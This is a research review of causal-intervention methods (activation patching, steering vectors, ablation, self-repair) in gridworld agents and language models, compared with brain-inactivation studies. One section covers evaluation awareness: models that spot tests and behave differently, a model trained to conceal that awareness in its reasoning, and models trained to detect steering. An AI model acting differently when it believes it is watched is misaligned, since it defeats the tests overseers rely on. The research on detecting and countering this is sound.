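Changing the grid is a fairly clean test for this language model agent, because its performance did not differ significantly when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. The maze-solving mouse, by contrast, is drawn to one corner. However, when the researchers removed a locked door but left its key in the grid, the language model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key.

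The patching tests used pairs of seven-by-seven grids that differed only in the position of the goal or the agent. They included only pairs in which the two grids had no best move in common and the model chose a best move in both. Each test copied activity from one run into the other, in either direction, at one of four places in the text: all the grid tokens, only the changed squares, the end of the prompt, or the end of the reasoning.

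Patching one layer at a time (layer 7, 15 or 23) never changed the model's chosen move in 456 runs. Patching all the layers together always changed it, according to the paper's appendix, but the main text reports this only for patches at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the patch left the choice unchanged in all 144 runs.

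The 456 runs may represent few distinct situations. Four places, three layers and two directions make 24 combinations, so if the researchers tried every combination on every pair of grids, they used only 19 pairs.

The success of the all-layer patches is also less informative than it sounds. Later tokens can access the grid only through the keys and values stored at the grid's tokens. If an experimenter replaces the activity at those tokens in every layer and leaves the rest of the text unchanged, the model computes exactly what it would have computed with the goal moved. This is the language-model equivalent of subtracting the cheese vector at the start square. Patching every layer at the token just before the action comes close to dictating the move, because it also copies the activity from which the model picks its next word.

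The single-layer failures are harder to explain. A patch to the output of layer 15 leaves the old keys and values in place up to that layer, so later tokens can still pick up the old goal from them. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information behind the choice is spread over several layers. The written reasoning may also explain the failures. If the original reasoning stayed in the text during a patch to the grid, the text would still have contained the argument for the old move.

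### Changing the reasoning instead

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a study of the same model by an overlapping team, provides evidence for the second explanation. Its gridworld has a key and a locked door, and the agent receives no record of its earlier moves. The written reasoning therefore influences everything the model writes until the model names a move, but is gone by the next step.

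In 396 trials, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with the first part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, then forced the model to name a move immediately. Although the correct grid was visible throughout, the model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning an average probability of about 60% to 67%, depending on how much reasoning they borrowed, and the move that matched the grid only 13% to 17%.

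The researchers could often change the model's move by adding a single sentence, in which the model appears to check the grid again and declares that its second choice is the correct move. When the model had given its original choice a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested move every time. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

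Edits to the activity had far less effect. A steering vector for a particular move, added over about the last 12 tokens of reasoning, produced that move in 3.6% of cases, and a random vector of the same size produced it just as often. Replacing all the activity at one layer over those tokens, the fixed-state test described earlier, produced the donor's move in 20.8% of cases.

This comparison between changing text and editing activations is uneven. The median piece of reasoning is 1,480 tokens long, so an activation edit over a 12-token window covers less than 1% of it, and the model has usually settled on its move by about halfway through. The unedited tokens still support the old move. Borrowed reasoning, by contrast, replaces the whole argument in every layer. The added sentence is short, but it states the answer outright, which makes it a little like setting the pooled next-action channels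 in the Sokoban network. Text does not automatically have more effect, though. When told to disregard the mismatched reasoning, the model changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

A fairer test would replace the activations across the entire reasoning, layer by layer, without changing its text. It would also let the agent continue, because these results all come from forced next moves, whereas an agent that takes one wrong step receives a fresh grid and reasons about it from the beginning.

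### Steering as a substitute for a changed setting

Sometimes the experimenter can't make the change in the environment. A company that wants to know how a model will behave with real users can test it beforehand, but the model may recognize the test and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Studying the model in real deployment instead would avoid this problem, but without the protection that testing is meant to provide.

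In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues used a sustained edit instead of changing the environment. They trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluation but not deployment. The model treated any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), steering the model toward deployment reduced the behavior it had learned for evaluations.

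The artificial setup makes it possible to compare an edit with a changed setting. The researchers decided what the model should do in each setting, so they know how it behaves when deployed and can check the steered model against that behavior, much as Mini and colleagues could check an edit against real cheese. Nobody has such a reference for an ordinary model, and the edit is most useful when the reference is missing.

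The model trained in the later paper is closer to the ordinary case. Its sign of evaluation awareness is not tied to coding, so researchers can measure it on many kinds of task. The model has to infer from the prompt that it may be in a test, instead of relying on a trained trigger such as a company's name. The training also stops it from mentioning this possibility in its reasoning.

The explanations for a gap in the maze also apply here. A prompt written for a test still contains clues that it is a test, and an agent will meet more of them in later observations, such as a customer database with only three customers. A fixed vector has to outweigh all these clues at every token, whereas a real deployment would not contain them. The vector may also represent the wrong thing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that probes for evaluation awareness can pick up the format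 of the prompt, and a steering vector built from similar contrasts could have the same fault. A model might then stop writing type hints because the edit made the prompt seem less like an exam paper, or because it made the code worse.

If a model can detect that its activity is being edited, the edit can also give it a reason to conclude that it is in a test, which is the belief the edit was supposed to remove. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven language models to report when they were being steered. The best detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts that were not in its training, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. Because these models were trained specifically to do this, the result doesn't show that ordinary models notice steering. Detection also didn't help the models resist steering, since they became easier to steer on one test of factual questions.

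## What a failed brief edit and a successful sustained edit prove

Editing an agent's activity at one step may leave its later behavior unchanged, while repeating the edit at every step changes it. The first result doesn't prove that the activity is irrelevant to the behavior, and the second doesn't prove that the activity normally drives it, because each conclusion requires an assumption that the experiment didn't test.

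### The argument from a failed brief edit

1. The experimenter changed a representation, R, at one step.
2. If later behavior depended on R, that change would have altered it.
3. Later behavior stayed the same.
4. Therefore, later behavior does not depend on R.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is a measurement. But the second premise can be false, because behavior can depend on R at every step and still stay the same when R is changed at only one step.

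A brief edit can fail even when the agent relies on the edited activation, and the simplest reason is that the agent recomputes it. The corridor agent makes a new copy of its memory at each step and uses that copy to choose its move. Editing the copy once causes one wrong step, so a researcher who checks only whether the agent reaches the goal will record no effect. The failed edit shows only that the change did not last, as when the Sokoban agent returned to a shorter route after the edit ended.

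A brief edit may also fail because it comes at the wrong moment. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a small language model on a number puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target, writes out every move, and can back up to an earlier position. The target can go in and out of reach several times in one attempt. An edit meant to make the model abandon a dead end has nothing to correct while the model is on a good path, so a test at that moment would probably show no effect.

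The same work reports a much more convincing null result than one failed edit at one step. A probe could predict from the model's activity whether the final answer would be right, with a score of about 0.94 near the end of an attempt (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers then tried to improve the model's reasoning by adding directions to its activity at different strengths. They took these directions from several places in the network and several points in the attempt, and built them in three ways. No direction helped consistently, not even those optimized to make correct answers more likely. However, the result comes from a single three-million-parameter model and covers only edits along single directions.

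An edit can also fail because it is too weak. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that boosting features in language models had little effect at low strengths and made the text incoherent at high ones. If an edit has no effect at the one strength tested, that strength may have been too low.

### When other components make up the difference

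Even a well-timed edit of the right strength can leave behavior unchanged if other parts of the network compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the first known example came from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, are largely responsible for copying that name to the output.

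*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally prefers the right name to the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Ablating all three name movers changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Ablating those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across model sizes and families, though it was rarely complete.

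Backup components are hard to find in an intact network. Gong and colleagues prove that two components can look identical by every individual measure, with no effect when either is ablated alone, even though one of them becomes important once the main component is gone. They therefore ablate the main components first, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head has grown. This method identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

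To test whether the growth was a general response to damage, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. Ablating those sets instead of the name movers gave a score of only about 0.40.

The newest account disputes that anything switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the core's signal on a scale λ, where +1 is normal, 0 is midway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right verdict:

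E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r = 1 and γ_r = −1. The component then contributes 0 in the normal network, 1 when the core's signal is removed and 2 when it is reversed. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated networks would think an idle component had taken over, but its response to the core, the slope γ_r, is the same in all three cases. Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, so they counteracted the core.

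Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach followed the same rule, and all seven had negative slopes. As the example shows, a component with a constant slope can look dormant in the intact network, so this account is compatible with much of what Gong and colleagues found. Ahmad and colleagues studied the four larger models on only one task and read the verdict at a single token. It is unclear whether the rule holds when a model generates text.

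Their scale also shows why "ablation" is a poor description of a dose. Suppose the core neuron's activity is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one, with a midpoint of 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 for the true statement, well past a full reversal, and λ = +2 for the false one, which doubles the signal the experimenter wanted to remove.

All this compensation happens within one run of the network. Repeating an ablation at every step therefore does not prevent it, though it does keep the network from restoring the ablated activity at the next step.

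### Recovery while the edit continues

An agent can sometimes recover from an edit even when the edit is repeated to counter recomputation. McKenzie and colleagues asked language models to explain 38 things, such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting an unrelated feature at every token. They set the strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In one response, Llama-3.3-70B first described standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The second attempt scored 75, although it included a stray reference to a law of optics.

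Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The count includes only explicit corrections, such as "wait, that's not right", so it misses cases where a model drifts back to the question without comment. Five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of design or training.

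The researchers found 26 features in the 70B model that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they zeroed random features that were active about as often and as strongly, the rate of successful restarts was 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them.

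A model can restart its answer without detecting the edit. The researchers gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. The off-topic text alone can prompt a correction, just as the next view of a maze can prompt an agent to turn round.

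It is less clear why the model stays on topic afterwards, while the feature is still boosted. In 447 successful episodes, the text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, the continuation scored 30.4, and with no passage it scored 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. Some of the rest may come from selection, because they chose episodes in which the second attempt had gone well but did not choose the comparison continuations that way.

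In such a response, the edit's effect is visible in the first paragraph, but a researcher who read only the last paragraph could wrongly conclude that the sustained edit had failed and that the feature doesn't influence what the model writes.

### The argument from a successful sustained edit

1. The experimenter held R at a chosen value at every step.
2. The agent's behavior changed to match that value.
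3. If holding R at a value produces the matching behavior, the unedited agent uses R to produce that behavior.
4. Therefore, R normally drives the behavior.

The third premise is wrong because an edit can make a network do things it does not do by itself. The quadrotors that avoided cameras they could not detect are a counterexample, since the controller supplied the information about the cameras. A fixed edit supplies no such information, but it can still produce the right behavior through a mechanism the network does not use by itself.

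Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily edits create activity that a network never produces itself. Suppose the pairs of values that two activations normally take fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its center. They prove that swapping single activations will eventually do this for almost any shape of natural activity. They also measured how far activity departs from its natural range under three common editing methods, including patching with a difference of averages.

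Activity outside the normal range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It can also reach the expected answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. In their small example, a network has four input activations and answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit computes

a + b − c − d

and is active only if the result is positive. For class A, the inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). For class B, they are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is silent for all four.

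The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit now computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network outputs "A", as the experimenter predicted, but only because of a unit that never contributes to "A" on natural inputs. Adding the same vector to the second B input also produces "A", but through a unit that does contribute on natural A inputs, so the outputs alone don't distinguish the two cases.

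The example network can be extended with a third answer, "C", and a separate context value. The edited input still gives "A" when the context value is below 0.75, but gives "C" when it is above 0.75. Without the edit, the context value would have to be at least 1 to produce "C". A fixed-state test with the context value below 0.75 would miss the switch to "C". An agent under a sustained edit moves through many contexts, and its edited actions help determine which ones it meets.

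Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited activity lies from natural activity and repeating the edit in different contexts. They also trained an editing method to stay closer to natural activity, which reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 in a synthetic task without lowering accuracy. They warn that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden routes.

### Small errors and direct control of the output

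A sustained edit has many chances to do damage. Suppose it causes a mistake unrelated to R in 5% of steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 92%. If one mistake can ruin the episode, the agent will usually fail, and a researcher who predicted failure will seem right whatever R represents. The effects of earlier edits can also add up in memory, as they did in the corridor.

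In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) adds the same direction at paragraph breaks so that a reasoning model spends less time checking its work. At full strength, the added vector is as long as the activation vector it changes. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.82 percentage points of accuracy. But on hard competition problems, the same model switched to Chinese in 37% of runs. Vitenko counts signs of doubt by looking for English words such as "Wait" and acknowledges that this misses checks in other languages. A fall in the count could therefore mean the model checked less, or only that it stopped writing in English.

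Success is also weak evidence when the edit is close to the output, as it was in the Sokoban network's pooled next-action channels. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds something similar in language models. In Gemma-2-2B, the middle layer contained information about all five kinds of fact the paper tested, but steering there had no effect. It worked only in later layers, where the steering direction lined up with the words the model could output.

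This result weakens both arguments. The model may still use the information at the middle layer, even though edits there failed. The successful later edits may have done little more than raise the probability of a particular word.

An edit's success depends even less on its direction when its strength can vary. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions, or even one neuron in each block of layers, can steer effectively if the strength depends on the context, but rarely do if the strength is constant. A researcher can test whether an edit works regardless of what its direction represents by using the same site and schedule to try to force behaviors that the agent never shows by itself. If the agent can be made to spin in place as readily as to head for a false goal, the edit's success is stronger evidence about the site than about how the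 agent represents goals.

### Brief silencing and permanent damage in animals

Neuroscientists have found that a brief edit can also mislead when it succeeds. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. A drug injection that temporarily silenced part of the motor cortex badly disrupted the skill in five rats. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still perform it when tested five to ten days later. One rat had both procedures. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discovery began by chance, when an injection damaged this rat's brain and the researchers decided to destroy the area completely.

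The researchers traced the cause in zebra finches. A small brain area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which controls the song. Finches whose Nif had been destroyed sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with a drug, the song lost its structure and resembled that of birds without a working HVC.

They then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with nearly complete damage, HVC's activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours and days, as did the song.

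Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif is "permissive" for singing. It supplies input that HVC needs to work properly, but not the information that makes up the song. Suddenly removing the input disrupts HVC, which then adjusts to its absence. As evidence, they point out that both the rats' and the birds' skills returned without practice, in each animal's own style.

Brief and permanent silencing could also give different results because the silenced area normally does the job, but another area takes over when the silencing is permanent. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tested this in mice trained to detect faint patterns, using light to silence the primary visual cortex. Silencing it on a third of trials made the mice much worse at the task. When the researchers silenced it throughout every session, performance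 had largely recovered by the first full day. They then went back to silencing it on a third of trials, and the deficit returned almost immediately.

If the rest of the brain had simply adjusted to losing this input, the mice should have coped with brief silencing at the end. The adjustment is unlikely to have worn off between sessions, because performance didn't dip at the start of each session with continuous silencing. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice use the visual cortex by default and can switch to something else when it is unavailable. Their result doesn't refute the finch study, since the two studies concern different brain areas and skills.

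The brain can have backups similar to those in GPT-2 Small. *Methods matter*, a guide to these techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Permanent damage to either area alone causes a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, also notes that the measured deficit depends on how long the area has been inactive and is often worst at first.

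Most of the recovery in these studies has no counterpart in a network with frozen weights. HVC recovered over hours and days, probably because its neurons became easier to excite, and the mice may have learned another way to do the task. A frozen network can't change in either way, so a memoryless policy with one component ablated produces the same action probabilities in its thousandth episode as in its first, given the same observations. Such a policy would give identical results in Quintana and colleagues' three stages. An agent with a memory can adjust during an episode, for example by reading its own mistakes, but a reset erases the adjustment.

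The same disruption can happen in artificial networks. Ablating one component gives later ones an input they may never have received before, and they can fail at work that doesn't depend on the information removed. In the finches, this failure faded, which showed that it was a side effect. In a frozen network, it can last as long as the ablation does, so a longer ablation won't show whether the failure is a side effect. Comparing the ablation with a patch from another natural run is more informative, because a patch can change the information while keeping the component's activity closer to normal.

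Bence Ölveczky, who led the finch and rat study, thinks these techniques may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does, according to the *Nature* news story reprinted in Scientific American. The third premise of the sustained-edit argument relies on the same inference from what something can do to what it normally does. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, was not surprised by the discrepancy. He thinks the brain works on several time scales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

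### Controls for timing and dose

A random edit should have the same schedule and strength as the real one. Vitenko adds random directions at the same paragraph breaks as the real edit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors at 109 settings with three controls: random vectors of equal size, vectors built after shuffling the example labels, and vectors that disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors do. The steering vectors shifted behavior by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero.

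One random vector isn't enough as a control, because random edits can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one, though the chosen direction had a much larger effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers and found that 72%, 60% and 40% of them had some consistent effect on the text. Most of these effects were indistinct, and none brought out the model's assistant character, whereas some of the real features did. The useful comparison is therefore with how often random edits cause the specific behavior being studied.

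A comparison of brief and sustained edits should include a pair with the same total dose, meaning the same sum of edit sizes. Even then, the two edits can have different effects. In the corridor, subtracting 2 from the memory once causes four wrong steps, starting immediately. Subtracting 0.4 at each of five steps, for the same total, causes only three wrong steps, and the first comes at the fourth step. A researcher should therefore report the size of each edit as well as the total, and try several values of both.

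The starting step should vary too, because delaying the edit by one step completely changed the result in the ring. Starting the same edit at each step in turn, in otherwise identical episodes, would show whether a failed edit was ineffective or just badly timed.

Release tests should stop the edit after different numbers of steps. If the agent has memory, continuing from the edited run's memory in the unedited run's environment, and vice versa, helps to separate a lasting effect in the network from a change in the agent's surroundings.

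### What each pattern of results supports

In the table, R is again the edited representation. Each reading assumes that random edits on the same schedule did not produce the same result.

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The effect lasts only while the edit continues | R can influence behavior, but the agent recomputes it or corrects for the change | Whether the unedited agent relies on R, and whether the edited activity is natural |
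| The effect outlasts release | Memory, generated text or the environment carried the change forward | Which of these carried it, until the researcher restores them separately |
| The edit works only early in the episode | The agent commits to a choice early, or later moves make the choice hard to reverse | Whether R still represents the choice after it stops affecting behavior |
| The edit matches a real change to the environment across many situations | R represents the changed feature in a form that can guide behavior | Whether the agent also uses other routes, and whether its activity matches as well as its behavior |
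| Both one-time and sustained edits fail | R is probably not needed at that site, if other edits of similar size there do work and ablating likely backups changes nothing | Whether another direction, layer or strength would have worked |
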